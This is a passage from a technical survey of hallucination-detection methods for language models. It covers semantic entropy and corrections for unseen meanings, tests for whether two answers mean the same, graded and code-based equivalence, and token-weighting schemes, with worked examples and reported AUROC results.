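The simplest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples, but this makes the estimate of semantic entropy worse. Another way is to extract more information from the samples. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), for instance, combines semantic entropy with the token probabilities of the same sampled answers. A third is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts semantic entropy from the model's internal activations during a single answer.

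Estimates of semantic entropy from a small sample are too low on average, because the sample misses some meanings and the standard estimate gives them no probability. If a model guessed evenly among 20 cities, its true semantic entropy would be 4.32 bits, but an estimate from ten samples could never exceed 3.32 bits.

### Correcting for unseen meanings

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they estimate the diversity of species from a small catch, and McCabe and colleagues borrowed their solution. The Good–Turing estimate uses $f_1$, the number of meanings that appear exactly once, to estimate how much of the total probability the sample covers:

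$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

In the Australian example only Melbourne appears once, so the estimated coverage is 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 belongs to unseen answers. The Chao–Shen estimate of entropy multiplies each observed share $\hat{p}_i$ by this coverage. It then divides each term by the chance that a meaning with that share would appear at all in $n$ samples:

$$\hat{H} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_i \log_2(\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)}{1-(1-\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)^n}$$

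The division hardly affects Canberra, which ten samples would almost certainly include. Melbourne's adjusted share is 0.09, and a meaning that rare appears in only 61% of samples of ten, so dividing by 0.61 raises its contribution from 0.31 to 0.51 bits. The increase compensates for other rare meanings that the sample missed. The total rises from 1.30 to 1.53 bits.

The formula breaks down when all ten answers mean different things, because the estimated coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore added a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on how strongly the answers entail one another, and used the larger of the two. They treated semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value and compared the ten-sample results with it. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correction more than halved the mean squared error for all five models they tested. On HotpotQA,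 whose questions combine facts from several texts, it reduced the error by about a third.

Ciosek and colleagues used a Bayesian estimator that accounts for all the ways the model's probability might be divided among meanings, including meanings that have not appeared yet. Each sample makes some divisions more plausible than others. String probabilities rule some out. For example, if one wording of "Canberra" has a probability of 0.3, the meaning must have at least 0.3. The score is the expected entropy over the remaining divisions. The monitor can keep sampling until the score is precise enough, so easy questions use fewer samples. On average, the method matched the AUROC of the standard estimates with 41% fewer samples.

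Grouping by meaning gives useful scores even from a single answer. But with one answer there is nothing to group, so wording still affects the score. The score depends on the probability of that exact string, and an unusual opening will raise it.

A more accurate estimate doesn't necessarily improve error detection, because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) refined the correction for unseen meanings. Their method estimated the number of meanings more accurately than simple counting at every sample size they tried, but its effect on error detection was less consistent. The table gives the average AUROC over twelve model-dataset pairings for Ciosek and colleagues, and over four datasets for Pan and colleagues.

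| Correction | Samples per question | AUROC, plain counting | AUROC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciosek and colleagues | 2 | 0.677 | 0.749 |
| Ciosek and colleagues | 5 | 0.765 | 0.781 |
| Pan and colleagues | 5 | 0.671 | 0.694 |
| Pan and colleagues | 8 | 0.703 | 0.709 |
| Pan and colleagues | 10 | 0.705 | 0.694 |

The corrections help most when there are few samples, and by ten samples plain counting was slightly better than Pan and colleagues' version. A second score in their results should be the same as plain counting but reached only 0.639 with five samples, so implementation details can apparently matter more than the correction.

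In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) had more success with a newer estimator of the missing probability. A variant of it ranked third in AUROC among the methods they compared, and only one other entropy-based score ranked higher.

Asking the question in different words also widens the sample. Tong and colleagues drew eight answers to each of three paraphrases. Without their improved grouping, this raised AUROC in three of six settings and lowered it in the other three, compared with ordinary semantic entropy.

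### When the correction brings wording back

The weighted version of semantic entropy divides by the total probability of the sampled answers, which discards a clue about what the sample has missed. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five answers to a question about whose coronation a march was written for. Two of the answers are spellings of George VI, and the others are "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". The five strings have a total probability of 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in the other, in the same proportions. After the division, both scenarios have a semantic entropy of 1.55 bits (the paper prints 2, but its probabilities give 1.55).

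Evidential semantic entropy keeps the missing probability and treats it as ignorance. It divides this amount equally among the observed meanings and a category for everything else. It also divides the probability of "queen elizabeth" between Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth. The scores become 1.83 bits for the first scenario and 2.20 for the second.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues ran 40 experiments with ten models and four datasets, using five short answers per question. Their method beat each of seven alternatives in a statistically significant majority of the experiments. The gains were modest. For Llama-2-7b, for example, AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.832 on TriviaQA and from 0.860 to 0.886 on arithmetic problems, but fell from 0.776 to 0.773 on SQuAD.

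Evidential semantic entropy has a serious flaw as a way to remove wording from the score, because the missing probability includes unseen wordings of meanings already in the sample. Suppose all ten sampled answers say "Canberra" in different words and have a total probability of 0.4. Ordinary semantic entropy is zero. The evidential version gives half of the remaining 0.6 to Canberra and half to "everything else", which produces shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and a score of 0.88 bits, although the model never named another city. The problem gets worse as the number of ways to say "Canberra" increases. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge that the method overestimates uncertainty for long answers and recommend it only for short ones.

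### What a live monitor cannot get from it

Semantic entropy is a property of the question and the model, so every answer to the question gets the same score. In the Australian example, the score is 1.30 bits whether the user sees "Canberra" or "Melbourne". The biography procedure is more specific because it includes the original claim among the answers it groups, but it still scores nothing smaller than a whole claim.

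A monitor that runs while the model is writing has to judge the current token, but semantic entropy can't be computed until the model has completed an answer or claim and the extra samples have been generated. The samples also don't line up position by position with the text being written. One answer may name the city in its first word and another in its fifth, so comparing ten separate answers can't show whether the entropy at the current position comes from the choice of city or the choice of how to begin the answer.

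## How should a monitor decide that two answers mean the same?

The score of a monitor that groups answers by meaning depends on how well it decides which answers mean the same. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi divide every method based on agreement into an equivalence test, which compares the sampled answers in pairs, and an aggregation rule, which turns the comparisons into one number. For semantic entropy, the test is usually an NLI model and the rule is the entropy of the groups. Hoche and colleagues argue that most research has gone into the rule, while the test usually comes from a model built for another purpose.

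### False splits and false merges

An equivalence test can separate answers that mean the same or merge answers that don't. Suppose again that six of ten answers name Canberra, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne.

| Grouping | Group sizes | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6, 3, 1 | 1.30 |
| Canberra answers split in two | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 1.85 |
| Sydney merged with Canberra | 9, 1 | 0.47 |
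| Everything merged | 10 | 0 |

The false split adds 0.55 bits of entropy that come only from wording, while the false merges hide some or all of the model's uncertainty about the city.

Splitting a group of answers always raises the entropy, and merging two groups always lowers it. McCabe and colleagues point out that false splits can therefore counteract the underestimate from having few samples. The two errors won't reliably cancel, though, because false splits are most likely on questions where the answers vary widely in form.

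Grouping mistakes seem fairly rare on short answers. An audit in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that a large NLI model's grouping was 94% accurate. Most of its mistakes were wrongly separating wordy refusals to answer. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used a small NLI model and found that 8% of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong.

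### What the usual tests measure

A monitor can also compare answers without an NLI model. It can use a sentence encoder to turn each answer into a vector, called an embedding, and then compare the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It can also compare hidden states, the vectors that the answering model computes as it processes the text, or prompt a language model to judge whether the answers agree.

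Hoche and colleagues tested the first three tests on answers to NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions from Google searches. They chose pairs of answers on which each test was likely to fail. The last column shows how the encoder they trained for this purpose scored the same pairs.

| Pairs of answers | Number | Usual test | Average score | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory, with only the key fact changed | 1,000 | Sentence embeddings | 0.91 | 0.45 |
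| Contradictory, with the same last four words | 491 | Hidden states | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Equivalent, shortest and longest correct answer | 1,000 | NLI model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Equivalent, full sentence and bare name | 1,000 | NLI model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Two sentences that credit *The Origin of Species* to Charles Darwin and to Alfred Wallace share a topic and nearly all their words, so their embeddings are close. The hidden states came from the last token of each answer, and two answers that name different actors may have ended in the same phrase. The NLI model did poorly when answers differed in length, because a longer answer that also gives the year of publication entails "Charles Darwin" but isn't entailed by it.

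The sentence encoder's high scores for contradictory answers are a problem because some equivalent answers score lower. Pairs of a full sentence and a bare name averaged only 0.36, and a threshold low enough to merge most of them would probably merge nearly all the contradictory pairs too. The table can't be used to rank the tests, because each was given pairs chosen to expose its own weakness. An NLI model may well do better than the encoder on contradictory answers.

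The NLI model's low scores are also correct as measures of entailment. They are mistakes only if the monitor is meant to check whether two answers give the same reply to the question. If the monitor ignores extra detail, an answer that names Darwin but gives the wrong year would join the correct group, and the score would miss any doubt about the year.

A language model used as a judge is more flexible, as Liang and colleagues note, because its instructions can specify which differences to ignore. The instructions must also specify how fine the groups should be. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, prompts a language model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class and to separate answers that recommend different drugs. These instructions conflict for ibuprofen and naproxen, which are different drugs in the same class. The paper accepts that several groupings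 can be valid. For an error monitor, the right grouping depends on whether the question asks for a drug or a class of drugs.

There is less evidence that such judges are reliable than there may appear to be. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a figure of 94% for grouping by a language model, but that figure seems to come from the audit described above, which tested an NLI model and used a language model only to check the groups.

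Tests built for English may not suit other languages. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, computed semantic entropy for answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They compared answers using LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder, and merged those with a similarity above 0.75, a threshold they based on native speakers' evaluation.

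### An encoder trained to compare facts

Hoche and colleagues' encoder takes the question and one answer and produces a vector. The cosine similarity of two answers' vectors measures whether they agree on what the question asks. The encoder processes each answer once, so 20 answers need 20 passes, whereas an NLI model needs a pass for each pair in each direction. Using the encoder reduced the time to compare 20 answers from over a second to about 0.03 seconds.

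Nobody had to label which answers meant the same. Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions, and a larger language model marked them right or wrong against a reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. Two right answers to the same question should mean the same, while a right and a wrong answer should not. If $s^+$ is the similarity of two right answers and $s^-$ is the similarity of a right and a wrong one, training minimises

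$$\max(0,\; s^- - s^+ + 0.2)$$

The loss is zero once the two right answers are at least 0.2 more similar than the mixed pair. Because the wrong answer belongs to the same question, it usually shares the topic and much of the wording, so the encoder has to tell the answers apart by the fact they state. When the wrong answers came from other questions, the mean AUROC of the best score fell from 0.759 to 0.705. Leaving the question out of the encoder's input lowered it from 0.759 to 0.742.

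Hoche and colleagues put the encoder into seven existing scores and tested each on 18 pairings of model and dataset. AUROC rose in 120 of the 126 comparisons. The best modified score had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best original score.

The results suggest that both the test and the rule matter, but the test matters more. Semantic entropy with an NLI model averaged 0.610. Changing only the rule, to a graded one (kernel language entropy), raised the average to 0.677. Changing only the test raised it to 0.726, and changing both raised it to 0.756.

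The size of the gain probably depends on how Hoche and colleagues collected the answers. They set no limit on length, so the answers varied in the way that causes trouble for an NLI model. Ordinary semantic entropy averaged only 0.577 on TriviaQA, whereas Tong and colleagues reported 0.828 on that dataset with Llama3-8B. The new encoder might help much less in a monitor that prompts for brief answers.

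Training on short factual answers also limits what the encoder can do. It worked with models not used in its training and on questions about images, but all the test questions had short answers. The gains were also uneven. After the change, the AUROC of the best agreement-based score rose by 0.139 on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, but by only 0.006 on ADVQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions about images.

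The assumption behind the training data fails when a question has several right answers. "Io" and "Europa" both correctly answer a question that asks for a moon of Jupiter, so that question would train the encoder to treat the two names as equivalent.

The training pairs also never contain two wrong answers. Hoche and colleagues give an example in which the encoder still groups matching wrong answers correctly. Two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France had a similarity of 0.98, about the same as two naming Paris. But a monitor also has to keep different wrong answers apart. If the encoder merged "Sydney" and "Melbourne" because both are wrong, a model that was only guessing would look confident. The improvement in AUROC suggests, though only indirectly, that such mergers are uncommon.

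Semantic entropy also needs a threshold for how similar two answers must be to go in the same group. Hoche and colleagues used 0.5, which gave the counting version an AUROC of 0.724. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 reduced the AUROC to 0.656, and raising it to 0.7 increased it to 0.751, so in this range wrongly merging answers hurt performance more than wrongly splitting them.

### Scores that avoid hard groups

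Any threshold treats a pair just above it as identical and a pair just below it as unrelated. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, object that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". They put the similarities between answers into a matrix, scale it so that its diagonal sums to one, and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

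$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log_2 \lambda_i$$

For two equally likely answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The entropy is 1 bit if the answers are unrelated ($s = 0$) and zero if they are identical ($s = 1$). If $s$ is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.47 bits. When every similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the formula gives ordinary semantic entropy.

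Nikitin and colleagues used an NLI model to score how similar two answers are. They gave each direction 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, then added the two scores. A short answer and a longer one with an extra detail would typically score 1.5 out of 2, whereas a strict test would treat them as completely different. They then applied a heat kernel, which also takes account of indirect links through other answers.

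Kernel language entropy outperformed semantic entropy overall across 60 pairings of model and dataset. With Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, it reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. With Falcon 40B on Natural Questions, the better of its two main versions scored 0.76, slightly below semantic entropy's 0.78.

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, were concerned with longer answers, which tend to fall into more groups. Once ten answers form ten groups, the counting version of semantic entropy is always 3.32 bits, however close the answers are. Their nearest-neighbour score instead compares each answer with all the answers in the sample:

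$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j}\exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i,a_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the similarity of two answers, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate. Similar answers make the inner sum larger and the score lower. With $\tau = 1$ and natural logarithms, ten answers with pairwise similarity 0.8 score −3.12, and ten with pairwise similarity 0.1 score −2.54. The negative values don't affect AUROC. Like kernel language entropy, the score includes semantic entropy as a special case.

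Across five question-answering datasets, the nearest-neighbour score averaged 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B, and semantic entropy averaged 0.79. For the older Llama2-7B, whose answers were about half as long, the averages were 0.80 and 0.79.

The similarity measure behind these results is ROUGE-L, which measures shared words in the same order and ignores meaning. It gives the conflicting answers "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" a similarity of 0.75, but the matching answers "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" only 0.4. ROUGE-L may have worked because the prompt asked for brief answers, in which most words matter. Nguyen and colleagues also judged correctness by word overlap with a reference answer, which could favour a score built on a similar measure. In McCabe and colleagues' comparison, the nearest-neighbour score ranked only sixth, while kernel language entropy shared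 the top ranks with two estimates of the number of meanings.

Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, still group the answers but let each one belong partly to several groups. In their example, nine answers name Sydney and one names Canberra, and the groups get weights of 0.87 and 0.13. Their formula would rarely give weights this uneven, because each answer's share in a group is proportional to one plus the cosine similarity. With a similarity of 0.5 between the two groups, the weights would be about 0.56 and 0.44, and the basic score would be 0.99 out of 1, even though nine of the ten answers agree.

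Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, returned to hard groups but formed them from embeddings. Their method picks some answers as centres and assigns each of the others to the nearest centre. It tries several numbers of groups, rejects any grouping that contains a loose group, and favours tight groups that are far apart. It had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 pairings of model and dataset, often by a small margin. For LLaMA-2-7B on TriviaQA, for example, it reached 0.801, and semantic entropy reached 0.784.

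Raveendran and colleagues tuned two thresholds for every pairing, using answers already marked right or wrong. A monitor may not have such answers for new kinds of questions. The method also forms at least two groups unless all the embeddings are practically identical. Ten different wordings of "Canberra" would therefore score above zero, which is the problem that grouping by meaning should solve.

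### Programs that behave alike

Two programs are equivalent if they produce the same output for every valid input. Two correct sorting programs may share almost no lines, while changing one character can make a correct program wrong.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, tested error detection on 1,711 programming problems in Python, Java and SQL, using five commercial models. Semantic entropy with an NLI model was close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.58 apart from one result of 0.74. It did poorly because the NLI model put nearly all the programs for a problem into one group. On prose answers of different lengths, the NLI model tends to make the opposite mistake and separate answers that mean the same.

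Bouchard and colleagues then asked Gemini-2.5-Flash whether pairs of programs would behave the same, and computed the entropy of the resulting groups. AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 for Python, 0.63 to 0.70 for Java and 0.67 to 0.84 for SQL. Scores that used this judge did best in 11 of the 15 model-language combinations.

Bouchard and colleagues checked the judge by running the programs. Over 93% of the programs in its groups belonged there, but it wrongly separated 10% to 18% of the Python programs and perhaps as many as 45% of the SQL queries. These false splits made the entropy too high, but the researchers found that the splits did not reduce AUROC.

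No procedure can decide equivalence for all programs, so every practical test is an approximation. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) runs the programs on a set of test inputs and groups those with identical outputs. If the programs have no random behaviour, different outputs prove that they aren't equivalent, so the only mistakes are false merges, where programs in the same group differ on an untested input. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses symbolic execution, which traces a program with symbols in place of particular inputs and can cover many inputs at once.

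Graded versions also exist for code. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) groups programs by their outputs and accounts for the distances between the groups. Bouchard and colleagues prefer running the code when good tests and a safe environment are available, and recommend a language model as judge otherwise.

### Long answers that agree in part

Two paragraphs can agree on most facts and contradict each other on one. Suppose they address the same 20 points and have an independent 95% chance of agreeing on each. They would agree on all 20 only 36% of the time, so a strict test that requires full agreement would count most such pairs as different in meaning. A graded test might give them a similarity of about 0.95, which describes the paragraphs well overall but hides the disputed point.

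The monitor therefore has to compare units smaller than the whole answer. Nguyen and colleagues leave multi-sentence answers to future work, but they describe an earlier method, LUQ, that scores each sentence separately and combines the results. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure for biographies is more precise because it turns each claim into short questions, and one sentence can contain several claims.

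A monitor that resamples whole biographies can count omissions as uncertainty. Suppose a biography gives someone's birthplace as Warsaw. Of 25 new biographies, 12 also give Warsaw, one gives Kraków and 12 don't give a birthplace. Support for Warsaw is only 48% if the monitor treats omissions as disagreement, but 92% if it uses only the 13 biographies that give a birthplace. Ignoring the other 12 keeps the model's choice of which facts to mention from affecting the result, but it also makes the sample smaller. If a detail appears in none of the new biographies, the monitor has nothing to compare it with and has to query the model about it directly.

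## Which tokens in a single answer should count?

To compare sampled answers, a model first has to write several of them. A cheaper kind of monitor scores only the answer that the user sees and gives its tokens unequal weight:

$$U = \sum_t w_t\,u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the uncertainty at position $t$, and the weights $w_t$ usually add up to one, in which case equal weights give the ordinary mean. Some methods use token entropy for $u_t$, while others use the surprisal, $-\log p$, of the token the model wrote.

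Even rough weights can help. In the earlier example, mean entropy ranked the correct answer, Canberra, as riskier than the wrong answer, Almaty. The opening word had 2.8 bits in the correct answer and 0.5 in the wrong one, while the city had 0.1 bits in the correct answer and 1.5 in the wrong one. If both answers use the same weights, the correct answer's score exceeds the wrong one's by $2.3\,w_{\text{opening}} - 1.4\,w_{\text{city}}$. The ranking is right when the city has more than 1.64 times the weight of the opening word.

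### Weighting tokens by deletion

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, started this line of work with a method abbreviated to SAR. It deletes one token at a time from the answer $s$ and measures how much the meaning changes. A small model reads the question $x$ with the full answer and with the shortened one, and rates their similarity $g$ from 0 to 1. The relevance of token $z_i$ is

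$$R_i = 1 - g(x \cup s,\; x \cup s \setminus \{z_i\})$$

Dividing each relevance by the total gives the weights, so the token-level score is

$$\sum_i \frac{R_i}{\sum_n R_n}\,\bigl(-\log p(z_i)\bigr)$$

One of their examples is a question about the ratio of an object's mass to its volume, which a model answers with "density of an object". The word "density" carries nearly all the meaning, but the model may be much less certain about "of", since it could have stopped after "density". The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

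| Token | Similarity after deletion | Relevance | Weight | Surprisal (bits) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| density | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| of | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 0.19 |
| an | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| object | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

The score is 0.38 bits, compared with 0.90 for the plain mean. The word "of" still contributes half of the score because its weight is small but not zero.

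Duan and colleagues also checked how common the problem was, using OPT-13b's answers to CoQA questions. Most tokens had low relevance, and together they accounted for more of the total uncertainty than the relevant ones, partly because there were so many of them. The comparison added up uncertainty over all tokens of similar relevance, so it doesn't show that a typical irrelevant token is more uncertain than a relevant one.

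The main test used four chat models with 13 to 33 billion parameters on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. All scores used five sampled answers per question, although the token weights need only one. The full method also compares the samples and lowers the uncertainty of an answer that resembles the others.

| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Surprisal, averaged over tokens | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.653 |
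| Surprisal, summed over tokens | 0.675 |
| Token weighting alone | 0.678 |
| Comparison of samples alone | 0.727 |
| Both | 0.724 |

Token weighting clearly beat the plain average but performed about the same as the plain sum. A sum grows with length, which helps if wrong answers tend to be longer. Most of the method's advantage over semantic entropy came from comparing samples. But in one test with an older model, OPT-30b on CoQA, token weighting and sample comparison complemented each other, scoring 0.723 each alone and 0.748 together.

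Deleting a token is an imperfect way to measure its importance. If an answer names Canberra twice, removing either mention changes little, so both get a low weight. *HalluEntity* (2025) attributes some errors SAR misses to similarity scores that barely change when an informative token is removed.

Deleting single tokens also works poorly for long technical words, because the pieces of one word can get quite different weights. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Word-Sequence Entropy*, deleted whole words instead and gave every piece the relevance of its word. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, they report an AUROC 4.99 percentage points above SAR's. They also changed the similarity measure to the lower of two ratings, so whole-word deletion may account for only part of the gain.

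### Filters by word type

A filter is a simpler weighting that ignores some types of word and treats the rest equally. The monitor in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses a text-analysis library to find nouns and 18 types of named entity, including people, places and dates, then averages the uncertainty of these keywords only.

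They tested it on 1,908 sentences from biographies that GPT-3 had written. GPT-3's full probability distributions weren't available, so they ran the text through a second model, LLaMA-30B, and used its probabilities instead. The table shows the results as they added one component at a time. The middle columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, in percent, for picking out false and true sentences. Higher is better, but the two columns aren't comparable because the chance level depends on how common each class is.

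| Score | False sentences | True sentences | Correlation with human ratings of whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 82.1 | 47.2 | 0.51 |
| Keywords only | 83.0 | 45.8 | 0.56 |
| + doubt carried forward | 86.7 | 54.9 | 0.59 |
| + entity types | 88.9 | 65.1 | 0.77 |
| + word frequency | 89.8 | 65.7 | 0.77 |

The filter did little by itself. It helped slightly with false sentences and made true ones harder to recognise, probably because correct names and dates often have high entropy too. One biography correctly says that the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto "was born in 1992". After "born in", the model could also have named a place, so the probability was split among "1992", "West" (for West Chester) and "Coral" (for Coral Springs). The filter keeps "1992" because of its high entropy and removes many of the predictable tokens around it, which makes the correct date look more suspicious.

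Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to compare a name or date only with candidates of the same type. If $c$ is the set of such candidates, the corrected probability is

$$p(t \mid c) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{v \in c} p(v)}$$

Suppose "West" has a probability of 0.5, "Coral" 0.3, "1992" 0.18 and "1991" 0.02. If only the dates count, the probability of "1992" rises to 0.9 and its surprisal falls from 2.47 to 0.15 bits. In practice, Zhang and colleagues inserted a type label, such as "date", before each name and let the model recompute its probabilities. This improved the results for true sentences by ten points, far more than the filter did. It does more than weight tokens, though, because it changes which alternatives count.

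The correction also narrowed the useful gap between the scores of badly wrong and accurate sentences. The average fell from 15.0 to 4.1 for badly wrong sentences and from 5.6 to 2.8 for accurate ones, so the ratio between the two averages dropped from 2.7 to 1.5.

Filters can also discard errors. "Churchill lost the 1951 election" is false because of its verb, which a filter that keeps only names and nouns ignores. A list of function words to skip may contain "not". Articles can matter too. In the image descriptions that Ha and colleagues studied, nouns after "a" were hallucinated far more often than nouns after "the".

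Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, combined a filter with a graded weight to decide when a model should stop and search for information. Their score for token $i$ is

$$H_i \cdot a_{\max}(i) \cdot s_i$$

The middle factor is the highest attention weight that token $i$ receives when the model computes any later token. The last factor, $s_i$, is 0 for words on a list of function words and 1 for all others. "The" has an entropy of 2.8 bits but scores 0 because it is a function word. "Almaty", with an entropy of 1.5 bits and a maximum attention weight of 0.4, scores 0.6. If a score passes the threshold, the system cuts the text at that token, runs a search and lets the model continue with the results.

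Because of the attention factor, the monitor can't score a token until the model has written at least one more. In tests with three models on four question-answering datasets, the system gave better answers than earlier methods that search during generation. This is only indirect evidence that the weighting works as an error monitor, because Su and colleagues measured the quality of the final answers, which also depends on the search queries and the documents found.

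### Weights from a trained encoder

The encoder from *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, which learned to tell whether two answers agree on the fact in question, also provides token weights. It computes a vector $h_t$ for every token and averages these vectors to represent the whole answer. A token with a long vector pulls the average further in its own direction, so the length of the vector, or norm, can serve as a weight:

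$$w_t = \frac{\lVert h_t \rVert}{\sum_{t'} \lVert h_{t'} \rVert}, \qquad U = \sum_t w_t H_t$$

Hoche and colleagues argue that training should give factual words the largest norms, because the encoder can separate a right answer from a similarly worded wrong one only if the key fact strongly influences the average. Suppose the city in each of the two example answers has a norm of 6 and each of the other six tokens has a norm of 1. The city then gets half the weight, and the opening word gets a twelfth. The Canberra answer's score falls from 0.49 to 0.33 bits and the Almaty answer's rises from 0.36 to 0.83, which puts them in the right order.

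The method needs a single answer and one pass through the encoder. It raised the mean AUROC of averaged token entropy from 0.640 to 0.678 across 18 model-dataset pairs. The gains varied a lot between datasets. The first three datasets contain questions about images.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Norm weights |
|---|---|---|
| ADVQA | 0.608 | 0.636 |
| OKVQA | 0.594 | 0.641 |
| VizWiz | 0.645 | 0.668 |
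| HotpotQA | 0.738 | 0.699 |
| TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.769 |
| WebQuestions | 0.589 | 0.655 |

The reweighting made the score worse on HotpotQA, although Hoche and colleagues write that it "strictly improves" token-level methods. HotpotQA questions combine facts from several texts, and the encoder learned from simpler questions, so it may give too little weight to the words where an intermediate fact is wrong. Across all the tests, the weighted score still averages about as high as the best original agreement-based method, which needed 20 answers.

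### The first word of a short answer

If an answer consists of just a name, most of the model's doubt should be visible when it starts the name. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, therefore put all the weight on one token. Their monitor skips whitespace, punctuation and fixed prefixes such as "Answer:" and takes the first token after them. It rescales the probabilities of the 100 most likely candidates so that they add up to one, computes their entropy $H$ and turns it into a confidence:

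$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

The result is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

Gabriel and Wang compared first-token confidence with agreement among samples, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters and 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of short factual questions. To measure agreement, they sampled ten more answers to each question, grouped them by meaning with an NLI model and calculated the share that matched the original answer. First-token confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement, and required about one eleventh of the computation for generation. Its AUROC was higher in all six pairings of model and dataset, but the difference was statistically significant in only three.

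The full distribution at one position may be more informative than ten draws from it. Agreement on only the first word of the samples reached 0.752, well below first-token confidence, although both scores are based on the start of the answer. Agreement is also a share of ten samples, so it can take only eleven values and many questions tie.

These results are compatible with the evidence that entropy at the start of an answer is mostly harmless, because they come from short answers. When a model replies "Canberra", the first token selects the city. When it replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the rule would select "The", and the score would measure uncertainty about how to begin the sentence. Gabriel and Wang limit their claims to short answers, and their method's lead was smaller on TriviaQA (0.016) than on PopQA (0.036). They suggest that sampling is more informative on TriviaQA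 because its answers are longer and more varied.

A monitor that checks only the first token can miss uncertainty that appears later, even in a short answer. If a model gives similar probabilities to George V and George VI, the entropy may still be low at "George". The monitor can also mistake a choice of wording for uncertainty, since entropy may be high at the first token when the options are synonyms such as "USA" and "United States".

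### Where a false statement begins

In a longer answer, the first token of a false statement may be the most informative. Snel and Oh (2025) studied this in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, using RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked the hallucinated passages. They recomputed the token distributions for four models and measured how well entropy separated hallucinated tokens from the rest. AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated passage but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens.

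Once a model has begun a false statement, the words already written make the next ones easy to predict. A model may be uncertain when it chooses "Almaty" but have little uncertainty about the later tokens that describe the city, even though those tokens are also false.

Averaging therefore dilutes the signal. The median hallucinated passage had six to eight tokens, depending on the model. If the first of seven tokens has 3 bits of entropy and the others have 0.2 each, the mean is 0.6 bits, a fifth of the peak. The same dilution lowers the AUROC in tests that score every token separately. If the AUROC is 0.8 for the first token and 0.52 for each of the other six, the AUROC for all seven together is their average, 0.56.

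The figure of 0.8 probably overstates how well entropy works as a monitor. Snel and Oh compared the hallucinated tokens with all non-hallucinated ones, many of which only finish a word or phrase and have almost no entropy. The start of a true phrase would also stand out from those tokens. A monitor has to distinguish the start of a false phrase from the start of a true one, which is harder. The AUROC for first tokens also varied widely between responses.

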